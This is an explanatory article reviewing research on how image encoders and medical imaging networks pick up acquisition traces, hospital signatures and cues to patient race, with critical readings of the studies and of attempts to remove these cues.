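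At 21% accuracy, a network would need many patches to locate a crop within the frame reliably from fringes. JPEG settings should be easier to detect because they are the same across the whole image, while fringes vary with position.

### What frozen encoders retain

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether widely used image encoders retain such traces. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other programs to use. Of the 47 encoders tested, 24 were contrastive vision-language models, such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with their captions, 11 had learned to classify labelled photographs, and 12 were self-supervised, meaning they had learned from images alone. The team froze the encoders and trained linear probes on their embeddings.

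To test for processing traces, the team altered photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. They used six JPEG settings (three quality levels, 75, 85 and 95, each with two ways of storing colour), three strengths of sharpening, three sizes (original, half and double) and four interpolation methods. On ImageNet, probes on contrastive vision-language models predicted JPEG setting, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy, while guessing would give 17% for JPEG setting and 33% for sharpening or resizing. Interpolation was the hardest to predict, though the best encoders were still well above the chance level of 25%. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The photographs had been through unknown processing before the experiment, so the probes detected the new traces on top of older ones.

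Nobody can change the camera after a photograph exists, so the team collected a new dataset for the acquisition traces. FlickrExif contains 356,459 photographs from 2000 to 2024, together with the camera information stored in their files. The team kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split between training and test data. A probe might still guess the camera from the subject, for example if people photograph birds with a particular kind of lens. To limit this, the team covered the central 95% of each image, which made the encoders practically useless for recognising objects. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that leaves a border about three pixels wide. (The corrected version of the paper applies the mask after cropping, unlike the version presented at a conference, and its 95% corresponds to 90% there.)

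From this border, the probes for every contrastive vision-language model correctly identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some did so more than 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance among nine manufacturers. The probes also predicted exposure, aperture, ISO speed and focal length well above chance.

This is strong evidence that a small part of the image can be enough, but it doesn't isolate sensor noise or any other single cause. The border may still show the colour of the sky, and both the manufacturers' popularity and typical image processing changed over the 24 years. Accuracy was also higher when less of the image was masked, which the team attributes to possible correlations between cameras and subjects.

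### When a trace helps recognition and when it harms it

To find out whether the traces also affect recognition, Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbours, the training photographs with the most similar embeddings. They varied which training photographs were processed the same way as the test photograph.

As a simplified model, suppose that sharing a class adds a to the similarity of two embeddings, and sharing a JPEG setting adds b. If all the training photographs share the test photograph's setting, those of the right class have an advantage of (a + b) − b = a over the others. If none of them share it, the advantage is still a. If only those of the right class share it, the advantage grows to a + b. If only those of the wrong classes share it, the advantage falls to a − b, and once b exceeds a, they are more similar to the test photograph than those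 of the right class.

The results fit this pattern. Accuracy changed little when the whole training set had a different setting and was typically only slightly below the baseline when settings were random. But for some encoders it changed a lot when the setting agreed or conflicted with the class. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect. Contrastive vision-language models were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least.

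An ordinary robustness test degrades all the test images in the same way, so it would largely miss this problem. The extreme cases are artificial, because the team had to build a separate training set for each test photograph. They could still occur in practice if, for example, most pictures of one class came from a single website.

The PairCams dataset contains photographs of 730 objects and scenes, each taken twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph of a pair, an encoder had to find the other in a collection. All 47 encoders did worse when the wrong pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. At least one encoder fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%. Because both photographs in a pair show the same thing, a difference in subject cannot explain the drop.

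The team suspects that training methods explain much of the variation between encoders. Self-supervised training often changes images' colours and blurs them at random, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. When the team trained a CLIP-type model with these random changes, its embeddings contained much less information about processing, and processing affected recognition much less. Information about cameras decreased less consistently. Random changes can't be the whole explanation, since SigLIP, another contrastive vision-language model, was trained without them and still encodes relatively little about JPEG settings.

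### Contrast and sharpness in chest X-rays

The contrast and sharpness of an X-ray depend on the equipment, the manufacturer's software and the settings that technicians choose. Differences in contrast and sharpness may have helped the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a test for such differences. These differences are hard to separate from signs of disease, because disease also appears as changes in local contrast.

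The team took 46,894 normal X-rays from one hospital, divided them randomly into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. With no disease to find, a network trained to separate the halves could use only the alteration. The team then applied these trained networks, or "detectives", to collections of X-rays with and without COVID-19. In one collection, both groups of patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. The detectives' AUC for telling these groups apart was close to 0.5, as it should be, and rose to 1.00 when the team added a contrast or sharpness difference between them.

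In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, the detective models separated patients with COVID-19 from the others with an AUC of 0.84 by sharpness and 0.81 by contrast, although they had never been trained to detect the disease. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on test films from that collection but 0.57 to 0.61 on films from three other sources. A network trained on the collection with matched hospitals scored 0.78 on its own test films and 0.75 to 0.79 on films from the same three sources.

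Contrast and sharpness probably explain only part of the diagnostic network's perfect score on COVIDx. Neither detective came close to 1.00, and other differences between the sources could also have helped the network.

### Stained tissue

Tissue slides go through even more steps. Technicians freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin, cut it into thin sections and stain them. They usually use haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a digital image. The dye recipe, the staining time and the scanner's optics, calibration and compression all affect the whole image.

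In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with slides from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, the average AUC for telling one site from the rest was between 0.964 and 0.998. Sites also treat different patients, so the team trained another network on clinical characteristics alone, such as age and tumour stage. Its average AUC was only 0.623, which suggests that differences between patients explain little of the first networks' performance.

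The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference. The Reinhard method matches the average and spread of the colours, and the Macenko method estimates the colour of each stain and rescales its intensity. Greyscale conversion discards colour. The average AUC for predicting site stayed above 0.850 in all six cancers after every normalisation method Howard's team tried.

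This is partly because these methods change colour and leave texture mostly alone. Howard and colleagues compared first-order statistics, such as the average amount of red, with second-order statistics, which describe how often particular grey levels occur next to each other. Normalisation reduced some of the first-order differences between sites but had little effect on the second-order ones. A blurrier scanner or stronger compression changes these relations between neighbouring pixels. Forcing the textures to match might remove more of the trace, but tissue texture also carries information about the tumour.

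The team then tested whether other predictions depended on the site by comparing ordinary cross-validation with a version in which no site supplied both training and test slides. Of 56 characteristics that networks could predict under the ordinary method, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUC for genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507 in breast cancer, but only from 0.883 to 0.795 in colorectal cancer. Predictions with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade and the type of breast cancer, changed little. The team acknowledges that the stricter method can also hide a real biological association if it exists at only one site, so a drop does not prove that a network used a shortcut.

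### Do pathology foundation models still encode the hospital?

Pathology foundation models are encoders trained on very large collections of tissue images, often from many hospitals. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that they still encode which hospital an image came from. Linear probes identified the source with over 90% accuracy for most models on lung cancer slides from five sites, and almost perfectly on lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. After Reinhard or Macenko normalisation, accuracy for most models was still over 80% on the lung slides and over 97% on the lymph node slides. Simpler classifiers based on distances between embeddings lost more accuracy than the probes, so normalisation seems to remove the most prominent part of the trace and leave a subtler part.

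A second experiment showed that classifiers can use the trace as a shortcut. The team trained classifiers to recognise tumour in the lymph node slides, with all the tumour images from one hospital and all the normal images from the other, then tested them with the hospitals reversed. Accuracy, which had been above 90% with balanced training data, fell below chance. Normalisation raised accuracy, but it stayed below chance.

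de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at which images lie close together in the embeddings of ten models. For nine of them, an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its medical centre more often than its type of cancer. The exception was Virchow2, and its margin was small. Linear probes on another model, Phikon-v2, predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83%.

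*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a larger benchmark that covers 20 models and 34 medical centres. All 20 models had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped to develop the benchmark, reports that the hospital can be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. Corrections applied after training reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it.

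More recent encoders still have this problem. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of them on lymph node images and identified the centre each image came from with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over centres) of 0.91 to 1.00. An encoder trained only on ordinary photographs reached 0.912, so a network can pick up these traces without being trained on tissue slides.

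All 20 encoders also distinguished tumour from normal tissue well, and they differed mainly in how strongly the hospital influenced distances between images. Images of the other tissue class from the same hospital were at least as close as images of the same class from other hospitals for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Hibou-L. An encoder can therefore perform well on average even though the hospital outweighs the biology for a sizeable group of images.

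The scanner's contribution is easier to isolate when several scanners digitise the same glass slide. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used such a dataset, with seven scanners and 13 staining protocols. It tested seven foundation models on matching an image of one spot to another scanner's image of the same spot, among 256 candidates. Success rates ranged from 75% to 98%, so for some models, changing only the scanner often made a different piece of tissue look more similar than the same piece.

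The researchers then adjusted each model so that images of the same spot had similar embeddings whatever the scanner or stain. Success rose to over 99% for every model in tests involving scanners or stains that the adjustment had not used. However, these tests used only tissue locations seen in training. When only the stain changed, success rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. These images came from adjacent sections with slightly different cells, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

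## What happened when researchers tried to remove race from medical images?

It is less obvious why an X-ray would contain information about the patient's race than about the scanner, and radiologists have generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary neural networks can do so very accurately. The researchers tested possible explanations and deleted parts of the images, but they could not find the cue.

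Much of the detail is in an earlier version, the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021). The team changed it significantly during peer review and added experiments (Ridley, 2022, *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*), so some figures differ between the two versions.

### Labels, images and scores

The labels were patients' self-reported races. Gichoya's team treats race as a social, political and legal construct, not as a synonym for genetic ancestry, which varies more within races than between them. A cue for race could therefore come from how people live, which illnesses they have or how hospitals treat them, rather than from biology. The study covered Asian, Black and White patients. It left out Hispanic patients, whom the datasets recorded inconsistently, and groups with too few patients, such as Native Americans.

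The main experiments used about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. In CheXpert, 4.8% of patients were Black, compared with 46.8% at Emory. The researchers used standard networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs. For each racial group, the AUC measures how well a network separates that group from the other two.

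A network called ResNet34 had AUCs between 0.969 and 0.992 on new patients from the collection it was trained on. When the team tested it on a different collection, the AUCs were between 0.914 and 0.983. The lowest were for Asian patients at Emory, who were only 3.6% of the patients there.

For other kinds of image, the team compared only Black and White patients. On chest CT scans, the AUC was 0.92 for single cross-sections and 0.96 when the team averaged the predictions for all of a patient's cross-sections. On two other CT collections, it was 0.87 and 0.90. It was 0.81 for mammograms and about 0.92 for neck X-rays.

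The external results are good evidence against a cue that depends on one hospital's habits. They can't rule out a cue that comes from a practice American hospitals share, like placing chest tubes in patients with a collapsed lung.

### Looking for an ordinary explanation

Body-mass index (BMI), an obvious candidate, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55 in CheXpert. Whether BMI had been recorded at all predicted it with an AUC of 0.52. In the mammogram collection, breast density alone gave 0.54, and density and age together gave 0.61. The 14 disease labels that come with the public X-rays gave at most 0.61 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.57 in CheXpert. At Emory, the team combined age, sex, disease and body build in three kinds of classifier, and the best reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the image networks there.

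Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether the networks did worse among patients with similar BMIs, disease labels or ages. At Emory, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99 in every BMI group. On X-rays labelled "no finding", it was between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as on all X-rays. The age comparison tested whether the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of worse living conditions and health care, which should have made race easier to recognise in older patients. For Black patients, the AUC across five age groups ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 and showed no upward trend with age.

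Bone density was another possible signal of race, because Black people have denser bones on average and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. The team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and trained new networks on the altered images. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.960 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 in CheXpert. The cap removes differences between the brightest pixels but leaves the outlines of the bones, and the team acknowledges that it could not check how much bone remained.

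Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site also predicted race well, for both chest X-rays and mammograms, so they were probably not just recognising which machine or site served which patients. Staff can still position patients differently or choose different settings on the same machine. The team assumes that everyone in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

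Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from their medical images* that they "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy". How much this rules out depends on how well the recorded variables describe what is in the image. An X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, which BMI doesn't capture, and the extent of a disease, which a label recording only its presence leaves out. So even if a recorded variable predicts race with a low AUC, a network could do better using the same characteristic in the image.

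Confounders can also add up. In the averaging model, it would take about 54 independent confounders, each as informative as the disease labels at their best, to reach an AUC of 0.98. A combination of weak confounders is therefore an unlikely explanation, but one or two strong, unrecorded confounders would have the same effect. Selection could also contribute, since race was unknown for 28% of patients in CheXpert and 15% in MIMIC-CXR.

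A network trained on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits badly with the other figures in the article's summary of experiments. Gichoya and colleagues don't discuss this result. The drop could be because balancing left far fewer training images, but disease could also matter more than it appears to from the labels alone.

A network can predict race from heart ultrasound by relying on differences in sex or age between the groups. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks to separate White patients from all others. With equal numbers of men and women in each group, the AUC was 0.57. The team then made the groups increasingly unbalanced, until all the White patients in the training data were men and all the others were women. The AUC rose towards 0.84,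 about what a network achieved when it predicted sex. A similar imbalance in age raised it towards 0.85.

Age and sex can't explain the X-ray results in this way, because at Emory, age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race poorly. But the ultrasound experiment shows that a network can use any visible characteristic that differs between the groups, including ones the researchers didn't list.

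### Deleting parts of the image

The removal tests used MIMIC-CXR, mostly with the DenseNet121 network, which had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.94 on intact images. The team trained new networks on the altered images in some tests and altered only the test images in others. The table combines the published results with details from the preprint. Ranges cover the three racial groups unless the table lists only one.

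| Alteration | New network trained? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine patches blacked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 (White against others) |
| One of nine patches alone | Yes | 0.60–0.88 (White against others) |
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels | Yes | above 0.95 |
| Resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Everything except the lungs removed | No | 0.68–0.74 |
| Lungs removed | No | 0.85–0.87 |
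| Salient region covered | No | 0.67 or higher |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blur | No | 0.64–0.72 |

The team divided each X-ray into a 3 by 3 grid and found that blacking out any one patch barely changed how well a network could predict race. With the least informative patch blacked out, the AUC was 0.91, so these networks probably scored about 0.91 on the whole image too. A text marker in one corner can't be the main cue, because a new network could still predict race whichever corner the team blacked out.

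In the second version of the test, the team enlarged a single patch to full size and trained a network on that alone. These were the AUCs for White patients against the others:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole. That is a fair description of the top row, but it overstates how well the other six patches did. The signal is spread unevenly over most of the film. It is also largely redundant. If the nine patches carried independent evidence, the averaging model would predict an AUC above 0.99 for the whole image.

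Filtering by frequency gave similar results. The team split each X-ray into waves and deleted those outside a circle for a low-pass filter, or inside it for a high-pass filter. A low-pass filter with a diameter of 10 keeps only waves that repeat at most five times across the image, which leaves little more than a few soft patches of grey. The AUC fell sharply only when the diameter was reduced to around 10. A high-pass filter with a diameter of 100 deletes every wave that repeats up to 50 times across the image. The AUC stayed high for diameters up to 100, although by then the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. (One caption in the preprint lists these numbers as radii, in which case the limits are 10 and 100 repeats.)

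Networks could also predict race from narrow bands of frequencies. In the preprint, networks trained only on the waves between diameters 25 and 50 had an AUC of 0.86 for White patients, and those trained on the finest band, between 125 and 150, had an AUC of 0.75. When the team deleted everything between 10 and 150, the AUC was 0.82. The team trained new networks for every filter, so these results show that each part of the spectrum contains information about race, but not which part the original network used.

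Lowering the resolution had a more gradual effect. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.96 at 160 by 160 pixels, 0.92 at 80 by 80, 0.84 at 40 by 40 and 0.72 at 16 by 16. At 4 by 4 pixels, where an image consists of 16 grey values, it was 0.63. That is no higher than the AUC from age, sex, disease and body build combined at Emory, and 16 grey values could well reflect a patient's build and position. Ordinary confounders are therefore enough to explain this result, but not the scores at higher resolutions.

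### Drops in networks that had seen only intact images

Apart from the most extreme cuts in resolution and the weakest patches, the largest drops came when the team altered only the test images. Blurring those images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. Blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, yet networks trained on filtered images did well until the chest had almost disappeared. The blur and the filters may have differed in strength, but the original network had also never seen a blurred X-ray. Hooker and colleagues' experiment with deleted pixels shows how much unfamiliar images alone can lower a network's performance.

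The same problem affects the lung test. The team used software to outline the lungs, checked the outlines by hand and tested the original network on the lungs alone and on everything else. The AUC was lower for the lungs alone than for everything else, and both were lower than for the full image. The team concludes that the network probably combined information from both. That is plausible, but the lungs also fill less of the image than everything around them, and an X-ray showing only the lungs on a black background looks less like a normal X-ray than one with the lungs removed. The test therefore can't establish that the lungs contain less information about race.

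The team located the salient regions with Grad-CAM, a common way to make saliency maps from a network's last layers, and covered the marked area with a rectangle. An AUC of 0.67 or more means that the rest of the film still helped the network. Testing whether the marked area mattered more than others would require comparing the drop in AUC with the drop from covering an equally large area elsewhere. Radiologists who looked at the maps found no anatomical structure that stood out consistently. On CT scans, predictions were about equally good for slices from the top, middle and bottom of the chest.

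### A weaker result from Michigan

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) had earlier found, in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, that race was hard to predict. They trained a network to distinguish Black patients from all others, using X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Its AUC was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). They suspected that even this result came from a link between race and other characteristics, since age alone gave an AUC of 0.61.

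Gichoya and colleagues suggest that transfer learning could explain the difference. Jabbour's team had trained its networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and then adapted them to the Michigan X-rays, and a mismatch between the labels might have lowered performance. Gichoya's team could not test this because it had no access to the Michigan data. Jabbour's team had not tried to predict race in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert.

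This reply is not very convincing, because the same procedure recognised sex with an AUC of 0.96 and pacemakers with 0.97. The size of the dataset seems a better explanation. Only 9% of the patients were Black, or roughly 75 in the training set and 23 in the test set. Pacemakers were equally rare, but they are conspicuous metal objects, so age is probably a better comparison, since its signs are less concentrated. In the Michigan data, the AUC for telling older from younger patients was only 0.72, while networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert reached 0.90 and 0.95. The Michigan patients were also sicker, so the number of training images may not be the only reason for the gap. But if a network trained on a small dataset misses much of the signal for age, it could easily miss the signal for race too.

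Jabbour and colleagues also tested whether such characteristics can become shortcuts. They trained networks to detect heart failure in data where the diagnosis matched one characteristic perfectly, then tested them on patients for whom the two were unrelated. With sex as the characteristic, the AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on data without the correlation. Performance also dropped substantially when the characteristic was race. A perfect correlation is an extreme case, but the result shows that a network may rely on race in a dataset where race is hard to predict.

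### Does this make mitigation hard?

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that models' recognition of race will be hard to control, and that it could be impossible to make medical imaging models "colorblind" by removing the relevant features. Stanford HAI's 2021 policy brief, *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System*, also warned that altering images may do little to remove bias from medical AI.

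There is strong evidence that simple edits don't remove information about race from an image. New networks could still predict race after the team had deleted any one patch, most of the frequencies or three quarters of the pixels. According to the preprint, only extreme degradation made race much harder to predict, and it would presumably ruin diagnosis too. These experiments didn't test the effect on diagnosis, because they measured the prediction of race and not of disease.

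The failure to find a cue is weaker evidence that it can't be removed, because a cue may be removable once someone identifies it, especially if it comes from how hospitals take the images. Later work has proposed such causes, and *RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders.

Most of these networks had learned to predict race, which no diagnostic network needs to do. In the preprint's one experiment on whether a diagnostic network encodes race anyway, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, then trained a probe to predict race from its internal features. The AUCs were between 0.80 and 0.86, so the network encoded race, but this doesn't show that it used race to detect disease. The published article nevertheless claims that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial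 groups. It bases this claim on disparities from earlier studies, and its own experiments did not establish any new ones.

Diagnostic networks seem to vary in how strongly they encode race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, did a similar experiment with MIMIC-CXR and found an AUC of only 0.639. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one per patient and randomly varied the training images, all of which may reduce the encoding. Their test set also had a different mix of patients, including Hispanic patients, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

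Sutariya and Petersen then trained new diagnostic networks on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. On MIMIC-CXR, cropping made no difference to the encoding of race. On CheXpert, which had supplied no training data, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 to 0.738). Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. They consider cropping an effective way to reduce the encoding of race. The effect is small, though, and appeared only on CheXpert, so cropping may have made the cue less consistent between hospitals without making it weaker.

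Jabbour and colleagues had some success without removing anything from the images. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia in data without the misleading correlation. They then froze all but the last layer, which they trained to detect heart failure in the skewed data. They reasoned that features learned for pneumonia would also help detect heart failure, and that a single layer would have little opportunity to learn a shortcut. When the skew was towards older patients, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The method also detected heart failure better when the skew involved race, but there were too few Black patients to measure how much less the network relied on race.

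## What is the network reading when it predicts race?

Deleting parts of an X-ray can show where information about race is, but not what that information is. Researchers have proposed four sources: how staff took and processed the X-ray, its overall distribution of grey levels, the patient's anatomy, and the medical or social circumstances behind the X-ray. All four could be right, because some are cues in the image and others are reasons why a cue differs between groups. For example, if patients of one race tend to be more ill when they reach hospital, staff will X-ray more of them in bed, which changes almost the whole image.

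### Standing or in bed

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front (the posteroanterior view). If the patient is too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine to the bed and usually take the film from front to back (anteroposterior). In this view, the heart is farther from the detector and looks larger, the collarbones tend to sit higher relative to the lungs, and exposure varies more. In MIMIC-CXR, 60.5% of frontal films are portable, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. If the portable share differs between racial groups, a network can guess race better than chance by recognising the view.

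*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) argues that such technical differences affect race prediction and contribute to underdiagnosis bias, in which a model misses disease more often in some groups than in others. Lotter reduced the difference between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026).

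An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a model scores diseased films two standard deviations higher on average than healthy ones, and bedside films one standard deviation higher than standing ones, whether or not the patient has the disease. With one threshold in the middle of all these scores, the model misses 7% of diseased bedside films and 31% of diseased standing films. If 60% of one group's films and 40% of another's come from the bedside, it misses 16% of cases in the first group and 21% in the second. With a separate threshold for each view, halfway between the average scores of that view's healthy and diseased films, it misses 16% in both groups, and nobody's race needs to be known.

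Lotfinia and colleagues found a pattern that such a shift in scores would produce. They tested 117 classifiers for 13 chest findings, built on nine public encoders. No classifier's AUC differed significantly between racial groups in either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. But at a shared threshold, the false positive rate differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 films without the finding. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases, as in the example. The result held even for an untrained encoder with random parameters.

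A difference in view could cause this pattern, but so could anything else that raises one group's scores, such as other illnesses. Lotter's correction is good evidence that the view contributes to unequal diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about race prediction, because a small difference in view can shift error rates without explaining much of how a network recognises race almost perfectly.

### Grey levels without the picture

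In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether race could be predicted from images stripped of spatial structure. They used 298,827 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR and three academic health centres, in Indiana, Atlanta and Minnesota. For each film, they counted how many pixels had each grey value from 1 to 255 and converted the counts to percentages. They left out zero because it often comes from later processing, such as rotating the image. This reduced each film to a list of 255 percentages, with no record of where any pixel had been.

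Models based on decision trees could still separate Black from White patients, with an AUC of 0.62 in MIMIC-CXR, 0.67 in Indiana, 0.70 at Emory in Atlanta and 0.74 in Minnesota. The paper's headline result is higher, an AUC of 0.77 for separating Black patients from all others in the pooled data, but the tree model's AUC and accuracy may have been swapped, which would make its AUC 0.685. The listed accuracy is 68.5%, although always answering "not Black" would be right for about 75% of the films, and a neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684 on the same task.

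Pooling the films also makes their source a clue to race. Black patients account for about 40% of the films from the three centres but only 18% of those in MIMIC-CXR, so knowing only whether a film came from MIMIC-CXR would give an AUC of 0.63. The results from single centres are therefore better evidence that grey levels contain information about race.

Gichoya and colleagues had reported that average pixel thresholds for different tissues gave no usable signal, with an AUC of 0.5. Both results can hold because an average discards most of the information in a distribution. If half the pixels in one group's films had a value of 100 and half had 150, while every pixel in the other group's films had 125, the averages would be identical, but the number of pixels at each value would separate the groups perfectly. Burns and colleagues found much subtler differences, with Black patients' films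 having more pixels with values from 10 to 65 and fewer from 170 to 190. Differences elsewhere on the scale could offset these in an average. The two results are also closer than they look, since the pixel counts alone gave an AUC of only about 0.6 in MIMIC-CXR, one of the two collections in which Gichoya's team tested bone density.

Grey levels are a cue, and they could differ because of the machine or the patient. A larger body absorbs more of the beam, so the counts still reflect build, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. They took Emory films from a single model of machine and divided them into four ranges of body-mass index. The AUC for separating Black from White patients was between 0.65 and 0.67 in every range. They also restricted the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, with the same machine model and tube voltage and a narrow range of exposure. Only 5,718 films remained, and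 a neural network had an AUC of 0.69 on them, slightly higher than without the restrictions. These characteristics can't account for the whole grey-level signal, although body-mass index is a crude measure of build.

The team does not claim that networks trained on whole images use grey levels in this way, and such networks may have better evidence.

### Bones, lungs and collarbones

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, looked for image features that change a classifier's answer. They trained one network to recognise Black patients from chest X-rays and another to generate realistic X-rays. They also trained the generator to copy each X-ray so that the classifier gave the same answer for the copy, which encouraged the generator to preserve whatever the classifier used. They then changed the generator's internal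 settings one at a time and recorded which changes affected the classifier's answer most. A panel that included a chest radiologist and social scientists compared the resulting images and tried to name the differences.

In the paper, more conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was Black. Larger upper lungs made that prediction less likely, as did collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs.

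The panel had expected high collarbones to point towards Black patients, because collarbones tend to appear higher on bedside films and Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospitalisation. Instead, the classifier associated high collarbones with White patients. One possible explanation is that the ratio of White to Black patients in the training data was higher among bedside films than among standing ones. If so, the classifier had learned a local pattern that could mislead it at another hospital. The panel also considered excessive curvature of the upper spine, which lowers the collarbones and often accompanies weak bones. But low bone density is more strongly associated with White patients than with Black patients, so this explanation would link low collarbones, not high ones, to White patients.

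The team altered the images and measured the effect on the classifier's output, so the results are evidence that the classifier uses these features, not just that it encodes them. The results don't show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on each feature. A setting that moves the collarbones may also change something less noticeable, and the experts could not make sense of every change the method produced.

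The result for bones is compatible with two earlier ones that seem to conflict with it. Gichoya's team could still predict race after capping the brightest pixels, but the cap left the outlines of the bones, and the new networks could also have used other cues. Burns and colleagues found fewer pixels in Black patients' films at grey values of 170 to 190, which partly correspond to bone, but denser bone may have higher values than these. Tissues also overlap in an X-ray, so a grey value doesn't identify a tissue.

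Anatomical differences can have social causes. Lang and colleagues stress that bone density may reflect nutrition or environment, and list lung volume as a probable confounder. Large upper lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some studies suggest that COPD is less common among Black people, while others find that doctors screen them for it less often.

In a separate test, Lang and colleagues found that exposure affected a classifier trained to detect abnormal films. The panel suspected that this, too, came from bedside films, whose exposure varies more and whose patients are often sicker. (The direction is unclear, because the results section associates abnormality with overexposed films and the abstract with underexposed ones.)

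### Illness and treatment

*RadDiff* describes an automated way to find differences between two sets of X-rays. One model writes a report on each film, and a language model proposes differences based on 20 films from each set and their reports. Another model then scores how well each proposal distinguishes the full sets. The best proposals go into the next round, along with close-ups of the relevant regions. On a benchmark of 57 known differences, the system's top proposal was right 47% of the time.

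The researchers trained a classifier to predict race using 15,000 X-rays, with equal numbers from White, Black and Asian patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They then compared the X-rays it confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. The White set had more large hiatal hernias, more overinflated lungs, more implanted drug ports ending at a particular point near the heart, and more breathing tubes about 3.5 centimetres above where the windpipe divides. Seven of the ten main differences for the Asian set described normal findings.

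The researchers' conclusion that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction is too strong. Hernias and overinflated lungs are features of the patient's body, and ports indicate that the patient was receiving treatment. The researchers don't report matching for age in this comparison, although their own comparison of COVID-19 patients had found overinflated lungs more often in older people. They also didn't test whether removing any of these differences changed the classifier's predictions. They describe the classifier as underdiagnosing Asian patients, but it was trained to predict race, not disease.

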